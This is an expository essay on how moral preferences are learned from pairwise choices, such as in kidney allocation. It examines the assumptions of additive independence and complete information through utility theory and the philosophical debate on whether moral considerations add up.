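# Additive Independence and Complete Information in Models of Human Moral Decisions

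## How moral preferences are learned from choices

Moral preference elicitation is the practice of building a numerical model of how a person judges moral cases from their answers about particular ones. Participants usually choose between two options. For example, a participant reads short profiles of two patients who need a kidney and picks which patient should receive the only one available. After a few dozen choices, a computer program estimates how much weight the participant gave to each patient characteristic in the profiles. It then uses these estimates to predict how the participant would choose between two patients who were not in the survey.

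Researchers want such models mainly for decisions that people cannot easily make one at a time. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has no time to consult anyone before a crash. They study kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm has to search a very large number of possible swaps, and any preference for one kind of patient over another has to be given to it as a number.

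Most of these models share two assumptions. Additive independence concerns how the properties of a case combine, and complete information concerns which properties the program has available. Both make learning much easier. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) collects reasons from psychology and philosophy to doubt that they fit the way people make moral judgments.

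### Cases, attributes and weights

In a typical question from the kidney-allocation survey behind *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), two patients would each gain 25 years of life from the transplant. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has 3 elderly dependents and has waited 5 years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no dependents and has waited 1 year.

Each of these four items is an attribute, or described property, of a case. Machine-learning papers call it a feature. Patient A becomes the list (10, 25, 3, 5) and patient B becomes (30, 25, 0, 1). The method assumes that the participant has a utility function, a rule *u* that gives each case a number, so that the participant prefers A to B exactly when *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B). Nobody observes *u* directly, so a program called the learner infers it from the participant's picks alone.

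It also needs a stock of candidate functions to search. That stock is the model class, and the most common choice is the class of linear functions:

*u*(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the values of the *d* attributes, and each w is a weight that expresses how much an attribute counts in the model. If the weight is positive, a higher value of the attribute favours the patient. If it is negative, a higher value counts against the patient, and if it is zero, the attribute makes no difference.

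A linear model needs only one weight per attribute. Three yes-or-no attributes make 8 possible patients and 28 possible pairs, few enough that Freedman and colleagues could put every pair to every participant. Ten such attributes make 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs. No one could answer all of those, but a linear model can predict a choice for every pair using ten weights.

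### The Bradley–Terry rule

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Participants in the kidney survey met some pairs again on later days, and some of them switched patients. The learner therefore needs a rule that turns a difference in utility into a probability. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule, also called the logistic rule:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

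Suppose that a participant's weights are 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting, and that work hours and life-years count for nothing.

| Attribute | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Adds to *u*(A) | Adds to *u*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The utility difference is 1.7. Since e^−1.7 is about 0.18, the chance of choosing A is 1/1.18, or about 0.85. Equal utilities would give a chance of 0.5, and a difference of 4 would give about 0.98.

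The formula uses only the difference between the two patients. Both would gain 25 years of life, so in a linear model the life-years cancel, and the answer doesn't help estimate their weight. The ratio of the weights determines how much of one feature offsets another. With weights of 0.3 per dependent and 0.2 per year of waiting, one dependent offsets a year and a half of waiting. The overall size of the weights determines how consistent the choices are. Doubling both weights doesn't change how the patients rank, but it raises the chance of choosing A from 0.85 to 0.97.

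*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the rule to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. In the ratio form, each item has a positive score π, and the chance that A wins is π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Setting π equal to e^*u* gives the formula above. The paper collects many arguments for the rule, and perhaps the most intuitive concerns odds. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 3 to 1, one might want the odds of A over C to be 6 to 1. Requiring odds to multiply this way for every triple leads to the Bradley–Terry rule. Its main rival, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses the curve of the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. In practice the two fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice of curve probably matters much less than the choice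 of *u*.

### Estimating the weights

The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. It compares candidate weights and keeps those that make the whole set of recorded answers most probable. In the example, weights of 0.3 and 0.2 give a choice of A a probability of 0.85, while weights of 0.1 and 0.1 give it only 0.67. A choice of A is therefore evidence for the larger weights.

That choice is weak evidence about the weights, because A is ahead on both attributes and almost any positive weights would predict it. A pair is more useful when A is ahead on one attribute and B on the other. If A had 3 dependents and 1 year of waiting, and B had no dependents and 5 years, the utility difference would be 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the chance of choosing A about 0.52. Answers to pairs like this one determine how much a dependent counts relative to a year of waiting. Some studies draw their pairs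 at random, while others use active learning, in which the current model is used to select the next pair likely to be most informative.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to gauge how many answers are needed. They simulated 20 voters with ten attributes each, estimated the voters' weights from simulated choices, and checked how often the estimated weights led to the same collective choice among five options as the true weights. The choices matched in 84.3% of tests after 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% after 100. Because the simulated voters had linear utility functions by construction, these results show how the amount of data affects accuracy but are not evidence that real people fit the linear form.

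### What the weights are for

The most direct use of learned preferences is to predict people's choices. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, must decide which of several hundred organisations should receive an incoming food donation. Researchers on the WeBuildAI project learned a separate utility function for each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), the functions used eight attributes, such as travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

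Weights can also be used to rank people. A committee sets the priorities for the United States' national kidney exchange, through a process that *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) calls opaque and ad hoc. Freedman and colleagues proposed learning the priorities from people's choices instead. They asked 289 people recruited online to compare patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or heavy) and general health (no other major problems, or skin cancer in remission), and they fitted one Bradley–Terry score to each of the eight possible patients. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. In simulations, it matched the highest-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring kind. This was a proof of concept, and they wrote that medical experts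 and other stakeholders would have to help set the weights for actual use.

The Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, supplied much more data. Noothigattu and colleagues took about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors, estimated 23 weights for each visitor, and averaged them into a single set for choosing among any options the car might face. Visitors gave roughly 14 answers each on average, which the researchers concede may be too few for accurate individual models.

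A third use is to report what someone values. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary people whose weights on sacrificing pedestrians have opposite signs. One would rather sacrifice pedestrians, while the other would rather sacrifice passengers. Both have a negative weight on the number of lives lost, which means they want fewer deaths.

Some of these uses need more accurate weights than others. Breaking ties in the kidney exchange requires little more than the right order, because the results hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order. A report on someone's values needs the numbers themselves to be right, and they are easy to overinterpret. In the kidney study, the top patient scored more than four times as high as the next. Freedman and colleagues point out that this reflects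 how reliably people chose that patient and does not mean that saving the patient is four times as important.

The approach is still widely used. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) says that a common way to learn how people want automated decisions to be made is to have them make forced choices between two options, then fit a Bradley–Terry or similar model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies linear utilities to real preferences about kidneys, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier applications and finds that standard elicitation assumes stable preferences and often a linear utility function.

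### Utility functions and utilitarianism

A utility function here records which case a person favours, whatever their reasons. It does not assume utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Keswani and colleagues (2024) mention people who hold a patient's past misbehaviour against him. Such a person's utility function gives misbehaviour a negative weight, whether or not anyone would be better off for it. A weight on years of waiting can likewise express the view that whoever has queued longest has the fairest claim.

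Even a strict order of priority can take this form. For example, a person might always favour the patient who has waited more full years and consider dependents only to break a tie. Weights of 10 per year and 1 per dependent reproduce this rule as long as no patient has ten or more dependents. A utility function cannot represent circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A forced choice also does not let people answer "I cannot decide", which is one of Flanigan and Si's main objections to the method.

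### Where the two assumptions enter

A utility function can represent many moral views, but a particular model class may not contain the way a given person actually decides, a problem called misspecification. Keswani and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who attaches more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young. No single weight per dependent can reproduce that rule, since a weight that suits a 30-year-old patient is too high for a 70-year-old. More answers do not solve the problem, because they only bring the learner closer to the best-fitting linear function, which still differs from the person's own.

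One of the linear formula's two assumptions is additive independence, which means that the utility of a case is the sum of separate contributions, one from each attribute. The person who cares more about young people's dependents violates this assumption. A researcher who suspects such a pattern can add a term for it, and Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that their model is linear in whatever features the modeller chooses, which need not be the raw attributes. But the researcher has to think of the right term before fitting the model.

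The other assumption, complete information, is that the list x₁ to x_d gives the learner everything the person explicitly uses to decide. Researchers draw up that list and cannot include everything. Before their main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to take into account. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The patient profiles included only the top three, so the fitted scores don't account for dependents, however much some participants cared about them. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's list can be criticised both for including gender and profession, which many people would refuse to consider in a matter of life and death, and for omitting how likely and how severe each injury would be.

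## What additive independence claims

A utility function *u* satisfies additive independence when one can write it as

*u*(x) = *u*₁(x₁) + *u*₂(x₂) + … + *u*_d(x_d)

where each *u*ᵢ depends on a single attribute. For a kidney patient, *u*₁ might give a number to every possible age and *u*₂ a number to every possible count of dependents. These functions can have any shape. The only restriction is that *u*₂ gives two dependents the same number whether the patient is 30 or 70.

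Changing one attribute must therefore move the total by the same amount whatever the other attributes are. If going from no dependents to two adds 0.6 to the utility of a 30-year-old, it also adds 0.6 to the utility of a 70-year-old. When the amounts differ, the attributes interact.

The standard example is a chooser who cares more about dependents when the patient is young. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose an extreme version in which dependents count only if the patient is young, perhaps because the chooser assumes that a young patient's dependents are small children. Let Y be 1 for a young patient and 0 for an old one, and let D be 1 for a patient with dependents and 0 for one without. The chooser's utility function is *u* = Y + 2YD.

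| | No dependents (D = 0) | Dependents (D = 1) | Added by dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (Y = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young (Y = 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Additive independence requires the two numbers in the last column to be equal. They are 0 and 2, so this function is not additive.

### Linearity is a stronger assumption

The linear model is the special case in which *u*ᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ for every attribute. A person's judgments can depart from it even if no attributes interact. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) mentions participants in a kidney study who treated the number of dependents as "none or any" and disregarded the actual count. For them, the first dependent might add 0.9 and the next two nothing. No single weight reproduces this, because a weight of 0.9 gives three dependents 2.7, and a weight of 0.3 gives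 the first dependent only 0.3. The rule is still additive if going from none to any adds the same amount for every patient.

The distinction appears only when an attribute has three or more values. A yes-or-no attribute has only two, and a straight line can pass through any two points.

Cousins and colleagues also ran a small test of linearity that did not involve interactions. They simulated five choosers who used thresholds, diminishing returns and similar rules. A logistic model with linear weights predicted 85% of the choices on average. Their own model, which fitted a free curve to each attribute and in this test allowed no interactions, predicted 89%. The result is weak evidence about the size of the problem, because the choosers were artificial and the gap is smaller than the standard deviations of 7 to 10 points. It illustrates, however, that a linear model can lose accuracy for reasons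 unrelated to additivity.

Machine-learning papers sometimes conflate additivity with linearity. Keswani and colleagues define additive independence as a sum over attributes and give linear utility as one example, which agrees with the definition above. But in their simulations of people who violate the assumption, the learner searches only linear functions, and some of the simulated people choose by small decision trees, which are sequences of if-then questions. Their example is someone who gives a higher utility to patients over 50 but is indifferent to the exact age, which is a threshold on one attribute and therefore additive. They set the depth of each tree to the logarithm of the number of attributes, rounded down, so a tree over three attributes has only one question and cannot contain an interaction. Deeper trees usually do contain one, because the answer to the first question determines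 what the second is about. A linear model's poor fit to these simulated people therefore reflects both nonlinearity in single attributes and interactions between attributes. Another of their simulations, in which the utility function includes products of attributes, tests additivity more directly.

### Preferential independence is a weaker assumption

A person's preferences satisfy preferential independence when their ranking of one attribute's values does not depend on the values of the other attributes. For example, someone might favour whichever of two otherwise identical patients has waited longer, whether both are young or both are old. Waiting time can matter much more to them in one case than in the other, as long as they favour the longer-waiting patient in both.

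Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, illustrates a failure of additive independence with dinner plans. A person wants steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. The person's ranking of tonight's dinners therefore depends on what tomorrow's dinner will be.

Every additive utility function satisfies preferential independence, because any values that two cases share contribute equally to both utilities and cancel in the comparison. The young-patient chooser violates preferential independence, since this person prefers the patient with dependents when both are young (3 against 1) but is indifferent when both are old (0 against 0). The preference about dependents therefore depends on age, but the ranking of ages doesn't depend on dependents, because this person prefers a young patient to an old one whether or not the patients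 have dependents.

Passing the test does not guarantee additivity. Fishburn gives a counterexample with two attributes, where x₁ can be 1, 2 or 3 and x₂ can be 1, 3 or 5. The utility of a case is x₁x₂ + x₁^(x₂).

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x₁ = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so preferential independence holds for both attributes. Now suppose that some additive function ranked the nine cases in the same order. The two 4s show that the person is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the two 6s that they are indifferent between (1, 5) and (3, 1). An additive function would have to satisfy

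*u*₁(2) + *u*₂(1) = *u*₁(1) + *u*₂(3)

*u*₁(1) + *u*₂(5) = *u*₁(3) + *u*₂(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves *u*₁(2) + *u*₂(5) = *u*₁(3) + *u*₂(3). The person should then be indifferent between (2, 5) and (3, 3), but they prefer (2, 5), by 42 to 36.

The argument uses only the order of the cases, so it rules out every additive function. Fishburn proves more generally that, for a finite set of cases, an additive function matching the person's ranking exists exactly when no chain of comparisons leads to this kind of contradiction. No fixed limit on chain length works for every finite set. He recommends trying to construct a violation, or writing the person's stated preferences as equations and inequalities and checking whether they have a solution.

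### The test with gambles

The term "additive independence" comes from the theory of choice under risk, in which people compare gambles as well as certain outcomes. Fishburn observed in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) that most procedures for rating people and products on several criteria rely on independence, often implicitly, but that nobody had satisfactorily defined it in terms of gambles. He proposed such a definition. In *Graphical models for preference and utility* (2013), Bacchus and Grove define attributes as additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities for each attribute taken alone. This means the person doesn't care whether good values of one attribute tend to occur with good values of another.

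Fishburn proves that 50–50 gambles are enough for the test when every combination of values is possible. (If some combinations cannot occur, they are not enough in general.) For the young-patient chooser, imagine that a coin toss decides which kind of patient gets the kidney:

- In the first gamble, the kidney goes either to a young patient with dependents or to an old patient without.
- In the second, it goes either to a young patient without dependents or to an old patient with them.

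Both gambles give a 50% chance of a young recipient and a 50% chance of a recipient with dependents. The first has an expected utility of (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and the second (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so the chooser prefers the first and additive independence fails. The test works because the chooser is indifferent only if *u*(1,1) + *u*(0,0) = *u*(1,0) + *u*(0,1), that is, only if dependents add the same utility for young and old patients.

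People can fail this test in either direction. Fishburn considers a person whose income in each of two years will be either $5,000 or $100,000. One gamble gives an even chance of two bad years or two good ones, while the other guarantees one of each in an unknown order. He suspects that many people would prefer the second. He adds that the condition may seem more reasonable when the attributes are of different kinds, but it also fails in Bacchus and Grove's example, where the attributes are health and wealth. Their imaginary person assigns a value of 5 to having both, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A gamble that makes all four outcomes equally likely is worth 2 to this person, while an even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5, although each attribute has a 50% chance in both gambles.

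Bacchus and Grove's person does satisfy a condition called utility independence, which lies between the preferential and the additive kind. It requires that a person's ranking of gambles on one attribute does not depend on the fixed values of the others, and this person prefers a better chance of health whether rich or poor. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, worked out what follows when each of two attributes is utility independent of the other. If the scale gives 0 to a baseline case (x₀, y₀), the utility function must have the form

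*u*(x, y) = *u*(x, y₀) + *u*(x₀, y) + *k* · *u*(x, y₀) · *u*(x₀, y)

The constant *k* measures the interaction, and the function is additive when *k* is zero. In the health and wealth example, *k* = (5 − 2 − 1)/(2 × 1) = 1. The young-patient chooser doesn't fit the form, because dependents add nothing to an old patient's utility and the formula for *k* would divide by zero. Keeney calls the additive function "commonly used" in his companion paper, *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, and shows that it is a special case of his results. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derive the additive function along with two forms that include interactions.

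Expected utility theory rests on a different axiom, also called independence, which Fishburn and Wakker (1995) trace to the reception of von Neumann and Morgenstern's work. Under this axiom, mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two a person prefers. The axiom concerns how probabilities enter a decision, and a person can satisfy it even if attributes interact strongly in their preferences.

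### Removable interactions

Suppose a decision-maker multiplies the years of life a patient would gain by the quality of life in those years. If each attribute can be 1 or 2, the four utilities are 1, 2, 2 and 4. An extra year adds 1 at low quality and 2 at high quality, so the attributes interact.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, since log(years × quality) = log(years) + log(quality). In base 2, the utilities become 0, 1, 1 and 2, so an extra year adds 1 at either quality. The ranking of the patients stays the same. If the function only has to rank patients as the chooser does, the logarithm works as well as the product, and the interaction was just a feature of the scale. For Fishburn, an additive representation of a ranking requires only that at least one of the functions that preserve the order is additive.

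The logarithm does not help with gambles. Consider an even chance of the best patient (2, 2) or the worst (1, 1), compared with an even chance of either mixed patient. With the product, the chooser prefers the first gamble, because 4 + 1 is greater than 2 + 2. With the logarithm, the chooser is indifferent, because 2 + 0 equals 1 + 1. The two functions rank every pair of patients the same way but imply different choices between gambles. In expected utility theory, adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by a positive constant preserves preferences between gambles, but a nonlinear transformation such as the logarithm can change them.

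For the young-patient chooser, no change of scale removes the interaction, even when outcomes are certain. The two old patients are tied, so any function that preserves the order must keep them tied. An additive function would then also have to tie the two young patients.

This depends on an exact tie. Suppose the chooser slightly prefers old patients with dependents to old patients without them, so that the four utilities are 0, 0.1, 1 and 3. These have the same order as the additive utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, which give 2 points for youth and 1 for dependents. The interaction is now removable, although the chooser's attitude has hardly changed and the gamble test still fails clearly (3 + 0 against 1 + 0.1). A ranking of four patients therefore gives little information about whether their attributes interact.

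### Why noisy choices bring the interaction back

Participants in kidney surveys choose between patients and never see a gamble, so one might expect that only the order matters and that removable interactions are harmless. That would be right if people always chose the patient with the higher utility and the learner could fit any additive function. (A linear model in raw years and raw quality would still be wrong, since it does not take logarithms by itself.)

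But most learners assume noisy choices and use the Bradley–Terry rule, so how often a person chooses each option carries information about the size of utility differences. The table shows this for the years-and-quality example. It gives the probability of choosing a patient who would gain 2 years over one who would gain 1 year, with natural logarithms in the last column.

| Quality of life, same for both patients | Utility = years × quality | Utility = log(years × quality) |
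|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, any additive function gives the same probability in both rows because the shared quality cancels. If a person picks the longer-lived patient 73% of the time at low quality and 88% of the time at high quality, no additive function can reproduce those frequencies, and a change of scale no longer removes the interaction.

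Cousins and colleagues give a general account of additivity in terms of choice probabilities. Suppose any patient has three altered versions: one with a single attribute changed, one with a different attribute changed, and one with both changes. Their condition is that the probabilities of choosing the original over each version with one change determine the probability of choosing it over the version with both. They add three other conditions: the order of presentation does not matter, the probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the one for A against C, and every probability between 0 and 1 occurs somewhere. Together, the four conditions imply that the choice probabilities come from a sum with one term per attribute.

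Under the Bradley–Terry rule, this means the odds multiply. When neither patient has dependents, the young-patient chooser prefers a young patient to an old one at odds of about 2.7 to 1. Between two old patients, having dependents makes no difference, so the odds are 1 to 1. An additive model would therefore predict odds of about 2.7 to 1 for a young patient with dependents over an old patient without, but the chooser's actual odds are about 20 to 1.

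The paper describes its condition on the two changes as "weaker than additive utility", which uses the term loosely. The condition is weaker on its own, but together with the other three it implies an additive utility function in the sense defined here, though not necessarily a linear one.

Fitting an additive Bradley–Terry model means assuming that *u*(1,1) + *u*(0,0) = *u*(1,0) + *u*(0,1) holds on the scale that determines the person's choice probabilities. This is the same equation as in the gamble test, and a ranking alone would not require it. The argument relies on the noise working the same way for every pair. If people answer more erratically when both patients have a poor quality of life, the frequencies could differ between the rows even though the utilities are additive. If a person makes the same choice almost every time a pair is repeated, their answers reveal little beyond the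 order of their preferences.

### Why modellers assume additivity

The most obvious reason is that additive models, even nonlinear ones, have few quantities to estimate. In one of Fishburn's exercises, ten attributes with ten possible values each make 10 billion cases, but an additive function needs only 100 numbers. Bacchus and Grove compare this saving to the role of independence in probability theory, where it made models with many variables practical.

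Additive models are also easier to interpret, because each attribute has its own curve that can be shown to the person whose choices produced it. Keswani and colleagues note that assuming additive independence and complete information and fitting a linear model can give an explainable account of someone's preferences. When attributes interact, the question of how much dependents count may have no single answer. For the young-patient chooser, the answer is 2 or 0, depending on the patient.

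The third advantage is that the learner can ask about one attribute at a time and combine the results. If utility is additive, a comparison between two patients who differ only in waiting time provides information about waiting time for all patients, whatever age and health the two share. Keswani and colleagues point out that this also makes it simpler for an active-learning method to generate its next question.

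These are reasons of convenience, and Fishburn warns twice in one chapter that additive utilities "might not exist in some situations where their use seems attractive". The single-attribute question is convenient but can mislead. Suppose a researcher asks the young-patient chooser about two 70-year-olds who differ only in their dependents. The chooser is indifferent and picks one at random, and an additive learner treats this as evidence that dependents do not matter at any age. But the chooser would have had a clear preference between two 30-year-olds who differed in the same way.

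## Whether moral considerations add up

Additive independence, as defined so far, describes one person's utility function. Moral philosophers have debated a similar claim about morality itself: that the rightness of an act depends on a sum of separate considerations for and against it. The best-known attack on this claim is Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988), which criticizes a common way of arguing from pairs of cases.

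### Arguing from a pair of cases

James Rachels gave the standard example in 1975. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones could easily lift him out and instead watches him drown. Rachels thinks the two men behave equally badly, and he infers that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

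1. The two cases are alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, any two cases that differ only in that factor differ in moral status.
4. So the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

Kagan rejects premise 3, which says that a factor that makes a difference anywhere makes a difference everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that the premise rests on an "Additive Assumption", the view that an act's status is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. For example, if killing contributes −10 to the sum and letting die contributes −4, replacing one with the other changes the sum by 6 in every case. If the factors combine in some other way, the change can depend on the rest of the case and may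 sometimes be zero.

One of Kagan's objections is that the method gives contradictory results. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* (Woollard, 2012) illustrates this with a mountain rescuer who is driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for life-saving treatment. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, and stopping to free him would cost the two passengers their lives. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the driver can only get through by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving past Charlie seems clearly permissible and crushing him seems clearly wrong, although the versions appear to differ only in whether the driver does the harm or allows it. If premise 3 is sound, Rachels's reasoning then shows that this difference matters in itself, which contradicts his own conclusion that it does not.

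Someone who believes in additivity can still argue that the paired cases are flawed. Scott Hill denies that the bathtub cases are properly matched, because Jones could have chosen between killing and letting die, while Smith never had the chance merely to let his cousin die. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men's behaviour is morally equivalent. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back to life.

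Warren Quinn replies by distinguishing how bad an act is from how hard it is to justify, which I think is the most useful reply here.

A considerable good might justify letting someone die without justifying killing them, yet an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. Quinn compares this to break-ins, where the right to keep the police out of one's home is easier to override than the right to keep out ordinary citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so their cases are weak evidence about which act is harder to justify.

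The horror of both cases may also hide a real difference. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's remark that two wines may taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. Kagan similarly complains that anyone who argues from pairs assumes our intuitions are accurate enough to detect any moral difference. But if they are not that accurate, his own conflicting pairs may reflect a mistaken intuition rather than a failure of additivity. The pairs still show that a verdict on one of them is a poor basis for a general conclusion.

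### Alternatives to addition

Kagan also asks why the factors should combine by addition and not, say, by multiplication. Woollard reports Kagan's view that other features of a situation can undermine the significance of a factor that normally matters. In self-defence, for example, many people think it permissible to kill a murderous attacker if there is no other way to survive, and also permissible to let the attacker die. The table uses the earlier numbers for killing and letting die, and an act counts as permissible if its total is at least zero.

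| | Ordinary victim | Attacker, if self-defence adds 12 | Attacker, if self-defence multiplies by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | −10 | 2 | 0 |
| Letting die | −4 | 8 | 0 |
| Difference | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both acts are permissible under both models, so the verdicts alone do not favour either model. The models give different results when another consideration counts equally against both acts. If that consideration contributes −3, the additive model makes killing the attacker impermissible (−1) but letting the attacker die still permissible (5). Under the multiplicative model, the two acts have the same total whatever is added to both. The choice between the models therefore depends on whether killing an attacker still needs more justification than letting the attacker die, or whether the attack has cancelled that difference. Logarithms turned the product of years and quality of life into a sum,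 but they cannot do the same here because zero has no logarithm.

### Redescribing the factors

A defender of additivity can answer that the relevant factor is killing a non-aggressor, not killing in general. Killing in self-defence lacks this factor, so the factor does not count against it. The same reply works for any other exception. For example, someone who thinks consent matters can change the factor to killing a non-aggressor who has not consented.

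Sometimes a redescription finds a consideration that the original list left out. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example that Graham Oddie drew from Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Virtue and happiness therefore interact. Oddie replaces happiness with a different factor, whether people get what they deserve, and the interaction disappears:

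| | Total value | From virtue | From getting one's deserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is a gain, because desert is a recognisable moral idea and two numbers now account for four values. But an additive description is not always possible. With four cases and two independent yes-or-no factors, one exists only if the four values split into two pairs with equal totals, as they do here (6 + 0 = 4 + 2). Oddie shows that there is no such description of a view on which virtuous happiness is better than the other three combinations and those three are equally good. There is none for the young-patient chooser either, because the utilities 0, 0, 1 and 3 cannot be split into pairs with equal totals.

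Brown considers Oddie's restrictions arbitrary. Independent factors cannot describe exactly five distinct cases, for example, because five is a prime number and the number of combinations is always a product. He drops the requirement that the factors vary independently and proves that every assignment of values to whole cases then has an additive form. His parts are statements that a case is *not* of a certain kind. Applied to the young-patient chooser, his formula gives:

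| Statement about the patient | Value |
|---|---|
| Not an old patient without dependents | 4/3 |
| Not an old patient with dependents | 4/3 |
| Not a young patient without dependents | 1/3 |
| Not a young patient with dependents | −5/3 |

The first three statements are true of a young patient with dependents, and their values add up to 3. The sums are also correct for the other three patients. But the method works only because it calculates the values backwards from the four answers, with one number for each kind of patient. It would work for any other four answers too, so additivity in this sense rules nothing out. The method also couldn't predict the answer for a kind of patient the chooser had not yet judged.

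Brown concludes that additivity is insignificant for values of this abstract kind. He grants that a stronger view, on which the values of the parts *explain* the value of the whole, would be significant, but he finds it very implausible. In preference learning, additivity is significant even without that view, because the researcher fixes the list of attributes before anyone answers, and additivity over a fixed list rules out many possible patterns of preference.

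In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz recommends redescribing the case whenever additivity seems to fail, by looking for a further consideration. For example, he likes riding his bike and he likes music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. He regards additivity as a structural constraint on thinking about value, not a substantive hypothesis, and accepts that in the worst case only the complete case might have basic value.

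Schwarz wants to preserve separability, which is essentially preferential independence. He notes that separability yields an additive form only under some technical background assumptions. These are needed, since Fishburn's nine-case example satisfies separability but has no additive form. Schwarz's policy is sensible advice for a theorist, but it gives no reason to expect the attributes in a kidney survey to be additive, because a survey designer chooses them partly for convenience and has not searched for the considerations that ultimately matter.

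### Whether reasons keep their weight

In another reply to Kagan, the factors stay the same and each keeps its weight even when the verdict changes. When someone kills an attacker in self-defense, the fact that it is a killing counts against the act as much as it would in any other case, but the need to save one's own life outweighs that fact. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* traces the idea that right action depends on the comparative weight of reasons to the 1930s, above all to W. D. Ross. In the additive version, a person ought to do something exactly when the reasons for it have a greater total weight than the reasons against it. This version assumes that the weight of each reason does not depend on which other reasons are present.

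This handles cases where one reason defeats another. It has more trouble when a reason seems to switch from counting against an act to counting for it. Keeling borrows an example from John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but the rain makes the heat less unpleasant. Suppose one ought to run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and not otherwise. Let heat have weight *a* and rain weight *b*, counted as positive when present and negative when absent. On a hot, dry day the total is *a* − *b*, and on a cool, wet day it is *b* − *a*. Both totals would have to be below zero, but each is the negative of the other, so no choice of weights fits the pattern.

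Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons takes such cases at face value. It holds that a consideration that favours an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another and count against it in a third. In kidney allocation, for example, a long wait usually strengthens a patient's claim, but it may not if the patient waited so long because they turned down two suitable kidneys. A holist would say that waiting time is not a reason to favour the patient in that case.

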